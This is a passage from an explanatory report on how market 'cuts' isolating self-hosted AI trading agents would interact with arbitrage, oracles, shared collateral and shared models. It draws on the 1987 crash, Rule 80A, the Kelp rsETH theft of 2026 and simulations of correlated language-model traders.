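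Faster selling also makes prices fall further. In Cont and Schaanning's formula, market depth grows with the square root of the time sellers take. Selling the Portuguese bonds in one day instead of 20 would make the price fall about 4.5 times as far, or 2.6%. Agents can trade much faster than that, although the formula is not reliable over a few seconds. A rate limit on sales would therefore reduce the damage even if the agents eventually sold the same amount.

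### What a cut leaves in place

After a cut, the same asset can have two prices. Suppose a token trades at $60 on an exchange that only the remainder can use and at $100 everywhere else. Normally, traders would buy at $60 and sell at $100 until the two prices met. This arbitrage would carry the agents' selling into the outside market. The cut stops it because nobody can move tokens or money across.

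But anyone outside can still look up and use the $60 price. A fund might use it to value its holdings, a contract might pay out according to an average of prices that includes it, and a lender might use it to set margins, the collateral that borrowers have to provide. None of these uses requires a payment to cross the interface.

For example, a borrower outside the cut owes $88 million against tokens worth $100 million. The lender values the tokens at their average price on four exchanges, one of which is behind the cut, and sells them if the loan exceeds 95% of their value. When the price on that exchange falls from $100 to $60, the average falls to $90. The tokens are then worth $90 million and the loan is about 98% of their value, so the lender sells them outside the cut. This sale lowers the price there, although no agent has sold anything outside.

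The lender could avoid this by using the median, which would still be $100, or by dropping the exchange from the average at the moment of the cut. Blockchain programs would need a similar rule, since they get prices from services called oracles. But ignoring a price is risky if it is the right one. If the token is worth only $60, a lender who still values it at $100 has $60 million of collateral for an $88 million loan.

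Outside traders may also sell because they think the agents know something, or because they expect many tokens to be sold when the interface reopens. Stock exchanges have already tested how closely two markets follow each other without arbitrage, once by accident and then on purpose.

### October 1987

A share index future is a contract whose value depends on a share index, such as the S&P 500. In 1987, the main contract traded in Chicago while most of the shares traded in New York. Arbitrage kept the two prices close. When futures were cheap relative to the shares, traders bought futures and sold shares.

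On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell 508 points, or 22.6%, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets. Pension funds and other investors who used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling as prices fall, sold futures worth about $4 billion that day. Arbitrage carried some of this selling to the New York Stock Exchange, but it worked badly because the exchange could not keep up with orders. The next day, the exchange stopped firms from using its electronic system for arbitrage, and futures at one point traded more than 10% below the index.

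This came close to cutting the link between two markets, but it didn't protect shares. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady concluded in January 1988 that shares, futures and options were really one market, and that the break between them had made the crash worse. Futures lost buyers who would normally have come from the share market, and their very low price, visible to everyone, frightened people who might have bought shares.

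Critics pointed out that part of the gap was an illusion, because an index uses each share's last traded price, and on those days many shares had not traded for some time. If half the shares in an index last traded at $100 but would now sell for $80, and the other half have just traded at $80, the index shows $90. Futures at $80 then look 11% too cheap, although all the shares would also sell for $80. The US futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), built a substitute index to remove this effect as far as possible. The economist Lawrence Harris (1989) found that stale prices explained part of the gap, and that the rest came from a real break between the markets.

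Arbitrage, or the lack of it, may also have had little effect on the size of the crash. Richard Roll, another economist, found that share prices fell by more than 20% that month in 19 of 23 countries, most of which had little or no trading of this kind. The crash is therefore weak evidence that cutting a link makes things worse, but better evidence that share prices won't necessarily hold steady once arbitrage stops.

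### Rule 80A

The New York Stock Exchange later restricted arbitrage on purpose, which gives a much better test. From 1990, its Rule 80A imposed the restriction whenever the Dow moved 50 points from the previous day's close. In a falling market, arbitrageurs could then sell a share only if its last price change had been upwards. The restriction ended when the Dow came back to within 25 points of that close, or at the end of the day.

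Overdahl and McMillan (1997), in *Another Day, Another Collar*, compared 39 occasions when the rule took effect in the middle of the day with 27 earlier days when it would have taken effect had it existed. Arbitrage fell to less than a third of the expected level, and arbitrage that brokers carried out for customers fell to less than 7%.

Even so, share and futures prices stayed together, though gaps between them took longer to close. The cost of trading shares, measured by the difference between buying and selling prices, didn't change.

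Overdahl and McMillan discuss two reasons why share and futures prices might stay close without arbitrage. A dealer in shares who sees futures fall can lower his own price at once, because he knows arbitrageurs will otherwise sell to him at the old price. Investors who want to sell can also compare the two markets and choose the one with the higher price, which pulls the prices together.

A cut between agents and everyone else would weaken both. Rule 80A lasted a day at most, so arbitrage was always about to return, whereas a cut could last for weeks. Few investors would have accounts on both sides. Losses could still cross if the dealer believes the other market's price contains useful information. If he thinks the agents are selling because their models have failed, he may ignore that price.

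Later studies of the rule disagree slightly. Ergun (2009), in *NYSE Rule 80A restrictions on index arbitrage and market linkage*, found that it did not separate the two markets. Goldstein (2015), in *Circuit Breakers, Trading Collars, and Volatility Transmission Across Markets*, found that it made share prices a little less volatile within the day. This effect was weaker in falling markets than in rising ones, so the rule is not much use against a fire sale.

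The rule also operated in easier conditions than a cut would. Fifty points was only about 2% of the Dow when the rule began, so most of these were ordinary bad days rather than crashes.

### Five seconds in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell very quickly and recovered most of the loss within minutes. An investment firm had been using a program to sell $4.1 billion of index futures regardless of price or time. At 2:45:28 p.m., the Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in the main S&P 500 future for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price began to rise.

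Trading in New York did not pause, and the disruption to many individual shares was worse after the halt in Chicago than before it. Dealers had withdrawn, so sell orders were matched with offers to buy that were never meant to be filled, some at one cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds.

US regulators gave the pause some of the credit for ending the crash in futures, but this was a single event, and the selling might have run out anyway. The broad share indices recovered along with futures, which suggests that the link between the markets carried the recovery as well as the fall. Cutting that link at 2:45 would have blocked some of the recovery along with some of the fall.

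Unlike a cut, a pause can give buyers time before the next trade. Agents behind a cut keep trading with each other at whatever price they can get.

### 24 August 2015

After 2010, American exchanges began to pause trading in individual shares and funds whose prices moved too far. On the morning of 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, they paused hundreds of them. WatersTechnology's *Revisiting Circuit Breakers After Black Monday* reported that index futures had already hit their own limits and that exchanges had paused more than 1,200 shares and funds. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, which means that many were paused more than once.

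The pauses caused trouble for exchange-traded funds, which own a collection of shares and trade like a share themselves. Dealers work out what such a fund is worth by adding up the prices of the shares in it. Without current prices for some of those shares, dealers had to guess, and many offered very low prices or stopped dealing. Two large funds both tracked the S&P 500, but at their lowest points that morning one was down about 8% and the other about 26%.

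Here prices diverged because information was missing, and people who sold the second fund at the bottom lost money for no good reason. This matters to a regulator who wants lenders and funds to ignore prices from the agents' market, because if most trading in a token takes place among agents, the price outside that market may be as unreliable as the second fund's price was.

### Halting everything together

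American exchanges drew the same lesson from 1987 as the Brady task force, and since 1988 they have had rules that stop trading in shares, options and index futures together after a large fall. As of 2020, trading stopped for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 fell 7%, again if it fell 13%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 20%, with matching limits on futures, according to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy. These rules halted the markets four times between 9 and 18 March 2020.

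When every market stops, falling prices in one can't push down prices in the others. But people who expect a halt may sell earlier, much as the prospect of withdrawal limits sped up the run on money market funds. MIT Sloan reports that China introduced a halt in January 2016 with a first threshold of only 5%. Prices hit it on the first day. On the fourth, trading ended for the day after less than half an hour, and the authorities withdrew the rule that evening. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, says regulators have designed such rules mostly by "intuition and trial and error".

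Even a halt like the American one would be incomplete for a cascade of self-hosted agents. Regulated exchanges would close, but the agents would keep trading tokens and contracts among themselves. Those trades would set the only current prices, and lenders who had to value collateral during the halt would be tempted to use those prices. Cutting links has an advantage over a halt because the outside markets stay open and produce their own prices.

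To benefit from it, regulators would have to decide before a crisis which prices lenders, funds and index providers may use after a cut. They could allow a price from the agents' market only if outside trading in the same asset had nearly disappeared, and require lenders to wait a few hours before selling collateral based on that price. In the example with four exchanges, the borrower would then keep the tokens unless the outside price also fell. The lender would bear the risk during the wait, so it would probably ask for more collateral from the start.

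## What happens when both sides rely on the same oracle or collateral?

In much of decentralised finance, programs make the loans using whatever price an oracle gives them, and no official could decide which price to use after a cut. Agents behind a cut and people outside it may borrow from different programs and never deal with each other. But if those programs use the same oracle or accept the same token as collateral, one fault can cost both groups money.

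The best evidence comes from a theft in April 2026 and two earlier market crashes. None is known to have involved a cascade of AI agents, but self-hosted agents that want to borrow would probably use the same kind of program.

### How a program decides to seize collateral

A lending program has no way to identify its borrowers or sue them, so it lends them less than their collateral is worth. It has a loan limit, say 80% of the collateral's value, and a slightly higher liquidation threshold, say 85%. Once a loan exceeds the threshold, anyone may liquidate it, which means repaying it and taking collateral worth a little more than the repayment. Many traders run software that looks for such loans all day.

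Suppose a borrower pledges $100 of tokens for a loan of $80. If the tokens fall to $94, the loan is just over 85% of their value. A liquidator repays the $80 and takes $84 of tokens, the borrower keeps the other $10, and the lenders lose nothing. If the tokens fall to $70 before anyone acts, no liquidator will pay $80 for them. The lenders are then $10 short, and this shortfall is called bad debt.

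Lending and liquidation both depend on the oracle's price. If it is too low, liquidators can take collateral from sound borrowers. If it is too high, the program misses liquidations and makes new loans against tokens that aren't worth the amount lent. If the oracle stops reporting, the program must either carry on with the last price it received or stop as well, which leaves nobody able to liquidate loans that are going bad.

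### Kelp's token

Kelp takes customers' ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and earns a return on it. In exchange, it gives them a token called rsETH, which they can turn back into ether. Kelp also offered copies of the token on about 20 other blockchains and kept one rsETH in a reserve on Ethereum for each copy.

At 17:35 UTC on 18 April 2026, a thief took 116,500 tokens, worth about $292 million, out of the reserve, while the copies stayed in circulation. This left more claims on Kelp's ether than ether to meet them. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (2026) lists 135 security incidents in the first half of that year, and this theft accounted for 31% of the losses.

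Selling so many tokens would have crashed their price, so the thief mostly borrowed against them. Within 46 minutes, the thief had borrowed about $236 million, nearly all in ether, from the lending programs Aave, Compound and Euler, according to Glassnode's *Anatomy of a Liquidity Freeze*. Most of it came from Aave, where the thief pledged 89,567 tokens for loans of about $193 million, according to Aave's *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026). A thief has no reason to repay, so in effect Aave's lenders had bought the tokens at 87% of their full price.

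The oracle reported how much ether Kelp officially paid out per token, and that rate didn't change. The thief's largest loan was $121 million, about 93% of the $131 million at which Aave valued the tokens backing it. Aave's liquidation threshold was 95%, so nobody could liquidate the loan.

The oracle worked as designed, as Glassnode and Aave both stress, but the design did not account for the reserve, which had fallen from 116,723 tokens to 223. This drop was publicly visible on the blockchain, so a program that checked the reserve before each loan could have refused the thief at once.

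### A freeze on an empty pool

On each blockchain, Aave pools the ether that people deposit and lets customers borrow it against many kinds of collateral. Depositors can withdraw only what nobody has borrowed. The ether available in the main pool on Ethereum fell from $689 million at 17:00 on the day of the theft to $1.5 million by 19:00.

The thief had borrowed only $122 million from that pool. Other customers, afraid of sharing a loss, took out most of the remaining $565 million or so. Aave later estimated that this loss would be about 1.5% of the pool if Kelp spread the damage over all its tokens, but nobody knew that on the evening of the theft.

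Depositors who were too late to withdraw their ether instead borrowed about $300 million of stablecoins against it, according to Glassnode. This helped empty Aave's pools of the two largest stablecoins, USDT and USDC.

| Time after the theft | Event |
|---|---|
| 46 minutes | Kelp pauses its token |
| 77 minutes | Aave stops new loans against rsETH |
| Under 1.5 hours | Aave's main ether pool is empty |
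| About 9 hours | Aave freezes its ether pools |
| 58 hours | Arbitrum's security council seizes part of the loot |

Sources disagree about when Aave froze the ether pools. Aave's incident report gives the early morning of 20 April, but Glassnode gives 02:28 UTC on 19 April, about seven hours after the main pool had emptied. Glassnode's date is almost certainly right, because Aave's notice of the freeze in the forum thread *rsETH incident* (2026) appears well before a comment posted at 11:35 on 19 April.

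The freeze blocked new loans and new deposits. Aave wanted to stop people from borrowing against ether before the stress spread to stablecoins, but the USDT pool was already almost empty and the USDC pool followed within three hours. Blocking deposits also closed the main route for new ether to enter the ether pool. On some smaller blockchains, Aave also cut the interest rate on ether loans to 3%, from between 8.5% and 10.5%. High rates push borrowers to repay, which refills a pool. Galaxy Research (2026), part of a cryptocurrency investment firm, describes the cut as a trade-off that spared heavily indebted borrowers but kept depositors unable to withdraw.

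Aave reopened its main pool to new deposits on 21 April. In the discussion of the *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)*, one user objected that this would speed up withdrawals and leave a larger share of any loss to those who remained. People with bots could withdraw each repayment as soon as it arrived, which ordinary depositors could not do. AI agents would presumably be good at this too.

An empty pool also makes liquidation harder. A liquidator who seizes ether normally receives the ether itself, but gets only a claim on it if the pool is empty. Aave calculated that if the price of ether had halved that week, $940 million of customers' loans on Ethereum would have been due for liquidation. About $101 million would have gone unpaid even if liquidators had done their job.

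Other freezes that weekend worked better because they came in time to prevent further losses, whereas the freeze on ether came after everyone who could withdraw had already done so. BlockSec's *The Decentralization Dilemma* (2026) reports that Kelp paused its token after 46 minutes, which blocked an attempt to take another 40,000 tokens, worth about $95 million. Aave's halt on rsETH loans stopped anyone from repeating the attack there.

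### What Arbitrum could freeze

The thief had moved part of the ether to Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results there. Arbitrum has a 12-member security council that can change the network's code in an emergency. Late on 20 April, New York time, nine members approved a temporary change that moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, out of the thief's control without using his or her key. The council acted with input from law enforcement, according to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*.

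So authorities can sometimes freeze a currency that has no issuer, if the network it is on has a body with that power. The thief's other 75,700 ether was on Ethereum, which has no such body, and the thief began to move it soon after the seizure. By 22 April, BlockSec had found about 46% of the total proceeds in 103 new addresses or on the way to them.

The council could use the same power to move anyone's money on Arbitrum. BlockSec, which thinks the council was right to use it, points out that only Arbitrum's governance rules prevent misuse. The power would be effective for cutting off a self-hosted agent, but the council could just as easily freeze funds by mistake.

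### Who paid for the loss

Aave's incident report estimated its bad debt at $123.7 million if every rsETH token lost 15% of its value, and at $230.1 million if only the copies on other blockchains lost value, by 74%. The first figure is lower because borrowers pledge more than they owe, and this margin absorbs the first few per cent of any fall. If only the copies on other blockchains lose value, the margins on Ethereum go unused. The paper *Bottlenecked* (2026) notes that these scenarios depended on how much people recovered and how they divided the loss, so neither figure is a final loss.

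Other companies offered to cover the shortfall. According to the text of an Aave vote published by Goverland (2026), about 88,000 ether had been recovered or was recoverable. That left contributors to provide about 75,000, worth some $173 million at the price on the day of the theft. By 28 April they had promised more than enough, according to OAK Research's *defi won but at what cost*. Some were protecting themselves, such as Lido, which had a product whose customers could have lost up to 9,000 ether. Lido offered up to 2,500 on condition that others covered the rest.

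Unchained reports that on 1 May a US court barred Arbitrum from moving the seized ether after families with unpaid judgments against North Korea claimed it. Investigators had tentatively linked the theft to a North Korean group, and the families' lawyers argued that the ether was therefore the country's property.

Aave liquidated the thief's loans on 6 May, but it first needed a vote to change the oracle's price, according to The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions* (2026). Aave's developers wrote in *AL Development Update* (2026) that ether was fully available again in all the affected pools by the end of May. Depositors who had waited could then withdraw, largely because outsiders had agreed to take the loss.

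### How far the damage spread

US exchange-traded funds that own ether seem to have escaped the run. The theft happened on a Saturday, and these funds took in a net $67.8 million on Monday and $43.4 million on Tuesday, down from $127.4 million the Friday before. BlackRock's funds took in more than the net total, while Fidelity's had small withdrawals.

Two days of inflows are weak evidence that something protected the regulated market. The funds hold ether, not rsETH, so the theft caused them no direct loss to pass on. A fund that had lent its ether through Aave would have been a much better test.

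Deposits across decentralised finance fell by about $13 billion in 48 hours, though lower token prices may explain part of this. Galaxy Research found that customers withdrew even from programs with little or no rsETH. Limiting who owes money to whom doesn't stop depositors from withdrawing if they can't tell which programs are safe.

### Did separation protect Morpho?

Morpho is a lending program that divides its loans among separate markets, so lenders in one don't bear losses in another. Glassnode reports that Morpho lost about $1 million, in two of roughly 500 vaults. Galaxy Research gives $1 million as Morpho's total exposure, the most it could have lost, so the actual loss may have been smaller.

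SparkLend, another lender, had no losses from the theft. Glassnode says SparkLend had dropped rsETH as collateral in late January, but Galaxy Research lists it among the programs that froze their rsETH markets after the theft. Both could be right if SparkLend had stopped making new loans against rsETH in January but still had some old ones.

Glassnode concludes that separating the markets made a large difference. However, Aave's customers on Ethereum owed about $1.16 billion against rsETH, more than a thousand times Morpho's exposure, so Morpho had far less to lose whatever its design. Separation may have helped keep that exposure small, since lenders on Morpho had to choose a market that accepted rsETH, whereas anyone who deposited ether in Aave's main pool automatically lent against it.

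The loan limits differed too. Aave let customers borrow up to 93% of the value of their rsETH, compared with 72% at SparkLend and about 75% at Fluid, a third lender. Suppose borrowers owe $1 billion against rsETH, all at the loan limit, and lenders recover whatever the tokens are then worth. This is what the lenders lose:

| Loan limit | rsETH loses 15% | rsETH loses 74% |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | $86 million | $720 million |
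| 72% | Nothing | $639 million |

The loss is the same whether the loans come from a shared pool or a separate market. In a shared pool of $6 billion, a loss of $86 million costs every depositor 1.4%. In a separate market of $1 billion, only the lenders there lose money, but they lose 8.6%. A stricter loan limit would have helped lenders more than separation with the smaller fall in price. The limit hardly helps with the larger fall, while separation protects the other $5 billion of deposits from the loss.

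Aave's own markets offer a fairer comparison, because all 23 have much the same software and managers. The 12 that didn't accept rsETH had no bad debt from it in either scenario. The other 11 accepted it, including one on the Mantle blockchain. The thief never borrowed on Mantle, and Mantle's ether pool was already separate from the one on Ethereum. But customers there had borrowed against copies of rsETH, and in the worse scenario the pool would have lost 71% of its ether. Aave froze the ether pools on Mantle, Base and Linea as a precaution, although the thief had used none of them.

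These markets also differ in size, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it suggests that avoiding shared collateral matters more for segmentation than having separate pools.

The thief also chose where to borrow. If Aave had been stricter, the thief might have gone to several smaller lenders instead, and those lenders' losses would now look like evidence against separate markets.

### A price that stopped

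A shared oracle can leave lenders that have no other connection relying on the same outdated price, as happened in the LUNA crash of May 2022. LUNA, a cryptocurrency, fell from about $80 to less than a cent within days. The oracle company Chainlink paused its LUNA price when the token was worth about 11 cents, and some lending programs kept using that last price.

LUNA soon traded at about one cent. Anyone could buy $1 of it, pledge it as collateral valued at almost $11, and borrow real money. If a program lent half the collateral's value, the borrower got more than $5 for each dollar spent. Venus, a lender on one blockchain, lost about $11 million this way. Blizz, a smaller lender on another, lost about $8 million, nearly everything it had.

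The paused price was a common shock that caused losses at both Venus and Blizz, and it didn't require either to owe the other anything. A regulator who mapped every debt and payment between them would have found no route for a cascade and might have declared them safely separate.

Oracles usually attach a time to each price, so a program can block new loans when the price is too old. That check would have protected both lenders. It wouldn't have helped Aave in April 2026, because the rate for rsETH was up to date.

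### One exchange's own price

On 10 October 2025, a price that one exchange did not share with others caused the trouble. Cryptocurrency prices collapsed that day after President Trump threatened China with much higher tariffs. Exchanges liquidated about $19 billion of positions that traders had taken with borrowed money, according to the data company CoinGlass. It was the largest such total on record.

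USDe is a dollar stablecoin that customers of the exchange Binance could use as collateral. Its price fell to about 65 cents on Binance but stayed close to a dollar in its main markets elsewhere. Binance valued the collateral at the price on its own exchange. A customer who held 1,000 USDe and needed at least $800 of collateral would have appeared to have only about $650, so Binance would have closed the customer's positions. The lending protocol Aave valued USDe at the price of USDT, another dollar stablecoin, so the price drop on Binance triggered no liquidations there.

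Binance later paid customers $283 million in compensation. It said that USDe lost its value there only after the wider market had reached its lowest point. Binance has an interest in saying so, but measurements from another exchange fit this account. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (Garcia Seuma, 2026) found that 88% of the forced selling on Hyperliquid after the crash began came in the half hour from 20:50 UTC. The wrong price on Binance therefore probably hurt its customers without causing the crash.

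Hyperliquid publishes every trade, so Garcia Seuma could measure the branching ratio directly. The ratio is the amount of further forced selling that each dollar of forced selling triggers by lowering prices. In the worst half hour, $100 million of forced selling lowered prices by about 0.33%, and each 1% fall forced another $59 million of sales. So $100 million of sales led to about $20 million more, a ratio of 0.2. A different calculation, which compares the $644 million sold in that half hour with the total of $733 million, gives about 0.12.

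Both figures are far below 1, which suggests that one large shock hit most traders at once and chain reactions added little. But the ratio covers only one exchange. Forced selling on Hyperliquid also lowers prices on other exchanges, and liquidations there can lower the price on Hyperliquid again, so the ratio for the whole market could be higher.

Hyperliquid also had a fund that took over failing positions, which kept 63% of the forced selling away from the open market. In the worst minute, the fund took $576 million out of $641 million. Garcia Seuma expects exchanges without such a fund to have higher ratios. The fund is a good example of a protection built in advance, since nobody could have arranged it within that minute.

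The fund couldn't cover all the losses, so Hyperliquid forcibly closed the positions of traders who were winning. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2026) reports that it closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes, and estimates that this cost profitable traders $45 million to $52 million more than was needed to cover the shortfall. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (Campbell, Hey and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found less harm, because the traders who lost their positions had bet on falling prices and got out near the bottom. Even so, an exchange that saves itself this way can send losses elsewhere. A trader who had made that bet to offset a holding on another exchange would have lost the protection while keeping the holding.

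The crash had little visible effect on regulated markets. The S&P 500 fell 2.7% that day, but American stock exchanges had closed almost an hour before the worst of the forced selling began, and the index rose about 1.6% the following Monday. Shares and cryptocurrencies had both reacted to the tariffs, and there is no clear sign that the liquidations then pushed shares down. However, investors had the weekend to calm down and Trump had softened his tone by Monday, so a crash on a Tuesday morning, with exchanges open, would have been a harder test.

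### When prices disagree

Sharing an outside price would have helped Binance's customers, but a shared price caused the losses at Venus and Blizz. A regulator therefore can't simply tell lenders outside a cut either to ignore the agents' market or to follow it.

A more careful rule could base new loans on the lower of two independent prices and allow liquidation only when both prices justify it. This would have blocked the cheap loans in the LUNA case and left customers' positions open in the USDe case. Waiting for the second price would delay some liquidations, so the lender would again need more collateral from the start.

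This rule would probably have failed in the first minutes of the Kelp theft. The thief mainly pledged the tokens and sold relatively few, which put little downward pressure on the market price. Checking the reserve would have worked, but that check is only possible for a token whose backing is visible on a blockchain.

A limit on how fast people can borrow doesn't require anyone to know the right price. Several users suggested one on Aave's forum after the theft. If Aave had allowed no more than $10 million an hour of new loans against rsETH, the thief could have borrowed at most $20 million, instead of $193 million, before Aave stopped such loans at 77 minutes. But honest customers who wanted to borrow $50 million would have had to wait most of a working day.

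## What if agents on both sides run the same model?

Agents can share a model, just as they can share an oracle or a token. Suppose a false report claims that a large stablecoin issuer has lost its reserves. Agents behind a cut and agents outside it read the report, run the same model on it, and sell the stablecoin. This is a common shock, in which one cause hits many parties at once without spreading between them. Nothing has crossed an interface, and the agents outside would have sold even if the remainder had never existed.

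Halting every agent outside the cut would not fully solve this. Some would sell before their operators stopped them, and people can follow a model's advice without using an agent at all. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, cites a March 2026 survey in which 62% of 938 American investors said they used AI tools for investment decisions. One provider had about 80% of the world's chatbot use that September. By the same month, the American broker Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading agents, according to Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*

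### A loss that doesn't average out

If each of 10,000 agents has an independent 1% chance of losing $10, about 100 of them lose it, and the average loss stays close to 10 cents per agent. If there is instead a 1% chance of a single fault that hits all of them, the average loss is $10 per agent when the fault occurs and nothing otherwise.

Nagaraj and Lee measure this difference with the average loss in the worst 1 − t of cases. Let M be the loss that the shock causes each agent, p the probability of the shock, and u the average ordinary loss. As the number of agents grows, the average loss per agent in those worst cases tends to

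Mp/(1 − t) + u,

provided that p is no larger than 1 − t.

With M = 10, p = 1% and t = 95%, the formula covers the worst 5% of cases. The shock happens in 1% of cases, all of them among the worst 5%, so one in five of the worst cases includes a loss of 10. The result is 2 + u, although the expected loss is only 0.1 + u. The table shows how the number of agents affects this result, leaving out u:

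| Number of agents | Each has its own 1% chance of losing 10 | One shock hits all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 2.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.12 | 2.00 |

A cut divides the agents into two groups, but a fault in the shared model still causes the same loss per agent in each group. For the agents outside, the result is 2 + u with or without the cut. If only a fifth of them depended on the model, the average shock would fall from 10 to 2, and the result would fall to 0.4 + u. Nagaraj and Lee therefore want regulators to act before anything goes wrong, by limiting how many agents depend on one model.

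### Deferring to others under stress

Agents on different models could still move together if they responded to each other. In a second result, Nagaraj and Lee assume that each agent's loss is its own ordinary loss, u, plus a fraction, k, of the others' average loss. The group's average then settles at u/(1 − k). If u is 0.15, the average is about 0.17 when k is 0.1 and 0.375 when k is 0.6. In the second case, each agent adds 60% of 0.375, or 0.225, to its own 0.15.

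If k never changes, a large group has higher losses but no extra risk of a bad outcome. The extra risk appears if agents defer to each other more in a crisis. Say k is 0.1 in calm times and rises to 0.6 in the 3% of cases when markets are under stress. The expected loss is about 0.17, but the average in the worst 5% of cases is 0.29, however many agents there are. These agents share no model or data source, but they move together because they all become more deferential at the same time.

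A cut would probably help little in this case. Agents could no longer copy those on the other side, but they could still copy those on their own, and both sides would see the same market turmoil. Nagaraj and Lee prove that dividing agents into groups reduces the extra risk if stress hits each group independently. Even then, about a fifth of the extra risk remains with 16 groups.

Nobody has tested whether AI agents defer more under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee call the idea a conjecture. They suggest repeating earlier herding experiments with tighter deadlines or conflicting information. If k did not rise, this source of risk would disappear.

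### Do AI agents follow the crowd?

Hansen and Lee (2025) reported the earlier experiments in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They gave language models a classic test of herding that other researchers had run on finance professionals. In such tests, each participant gets a private hint about an asset's value and can see what earlier participants did. Herding means ignoring the hint and following the others.

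The models herded less than the professionals. Nagaraj and Lee, whose paper shares an author with the experiment, report that the models followed their private hint 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models abandoned their own information to herd in at most 9% of their decisions, and the professionals did so in about 20%.

When Hansen and Lee told the models to maximise profit, the models started to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable, though they missed most chances to do so. They also followed it more often when it wasn't profitable. An operator's instructions can therefore change how much an agent defers to others.

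The low rate of herding is reassuring about the risk that agents copy each other, but it is weak evidence that a common shock would not make them act alike. Participants in the experiment could receive different hints, while thousands of agents in a real market may get the same hint from the same news service. Agents that trust their own information will then do the same thing without observing each other.

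### Deciding alone and deciding alike

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make similar decisions without any contact with each other. They gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in recent price trends, analysts' opinions and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. Any good trader should respond to that gap, so the researchers removed its effect and compared the variation that remained in each model's decisions.

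More capable models resembled each other more, but having the same developer made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues estimate that even a very large mix of these models would keep about half of a single model's variance, whereas a large mix of independent models would keep almost none.

Seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the sample is small. Ross and colleagues also averaged five answers from each model to each scenario. Averaging removes some of the randomness that would make real agents differ, so single decisions could be less similar.

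Other experiments also suggest that models resemble each other. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) describes a trading game in which human players often produce price bubbles. Language models mostly kept prices near the true value and finished with more equal amounts of money than people did. Wang and Saxena cite a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

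The two sides of a cut will often run different models, because self-hosted agents need downloadable models while many people and companies outside rent closed ones. If capable models reach similar decisions regardless of who made them, this difference protects the outside less than one might expect.

### When the shared information is wrong

Similar decisions can be useful if they are good. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market for one asset, in which AI traders gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the asset's true value.

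They then gave every AI trader eight comments per round, all claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. But when the comments were mixed, every trade moved the price in the right direction. The test was harsh, since the comments were unanimous and included instructions to use a lower value. Real news is rarely that consistent, though it might be for a few minutes after a convincing hoax.

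Wang and Saxena tested hoaxes on three models, one each from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google. All three sold their whole position after one fake headline. They did the same when given a fake press release from 2000 that had cut the market value of Emulex, an American technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Wang and Saxena then simulated a market with 400 agents that decided as these models did, and the fake headline crashed the price in every run.

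Another simulation, without false news, began with a crash about as large as the one in May 2010. Adding 400 agents that sell when prices fall deepened the crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. This combines a common cause with contagion, because the agents all follow the same rule and each sale also lowers the price that the others react to. If a cut isolated half of the agents, the other half would still react to the original fall and to each other's sales.

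The effect of 400 agents depends on how much they own relative to the size of the market, so the 17.3% figure is not a forecast. The simulations are more useful for comparing safeguards. The pause that American exchanges apply to large shares did not start in any of 300 runs with the fake headline. Automatic halts and loss limits that worked without input from the model removed both the headline crash and the extra fall. Wang and Saxena examined the code of seven published trading agents, and none enforced such a limit.

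### Where the number of models matters

If sharing one model is the problem, using several seems like the obvious remedy. Kohli tested this in a simulation of automated wealth advice, using real returns from 1990 to 2022 for 20 large American shares. The simulated agents followed fixed rules instead of running language models, and Kohli based the similarity of their opinions on measurements by Ross and colleagues.

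Each agent used its model's assessments to choose between shares. Many also had an automatic rule for limiting risk. Some sold when prices became more volatile, and others halved a client's investments after a 15% loss. Kohli measured how far the agents pushed down the whole market over five days, using the fall that only 1% of five-day periods exceeded.

With agents managing 5% of the market, this fall was about 1.4%. Spreading clients evenly over ten providers, instead of leaving 80% with one, did not measurably change it. Opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, so they had little effect on the market as a whole. The large falls came from the automatic rules, which sold everything at once regardless of which model the agent used.

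Kohli also says that relying on few models causes crowding in individual shares, but the effect was small in the simulation. Spreading clients over more providers reduced crowding by about 5% when agents acted on strong opinions and made no measurable difference when they didn't. Giving clients more personal advice reduced crowding by up to 15%.

The number of models mattered much more when Kohli fed the agents false information for five days:

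| Who received the false information | Fall it caused |
|---|---|
| Every provider, one of which has 80% of clients | 1.22% |
| Every provider, with ten of equal size | 1.28% |
| Only a provider with 80% of clients | 1.05% |
| Only a provider with 40% of clients | 0.67% |
| Only a provider with 10% of clients | 0.19% |

Using several models therefore limits the damage from a fault in one of them, such as a bad update. It doesn't help against news that misleads all of them, as Wang and Saxena's headline did.

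In Kohli's results, the price fall grew more slowly than the agents' share of the market, because the first sales move the price most. Kohli estimates that halving the agents' share would reduce the fall by only about 28%. So if the remainder made up half of all the agents and sold for the same reason as everyone else, a cut that kept all the remainder's sales out of the market would still leave most of the fall.

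These results come from a preprint by one independent researcher. The simulation has no investors who buy when shares look cheap, which could make the falls too large. It also leaves out bonds and small, thinly traded assets, where agents could do more damage. Kohli notes that large-scale data on trades by real wealth-management agents do not yet exist.

### Contagion or a common cause?

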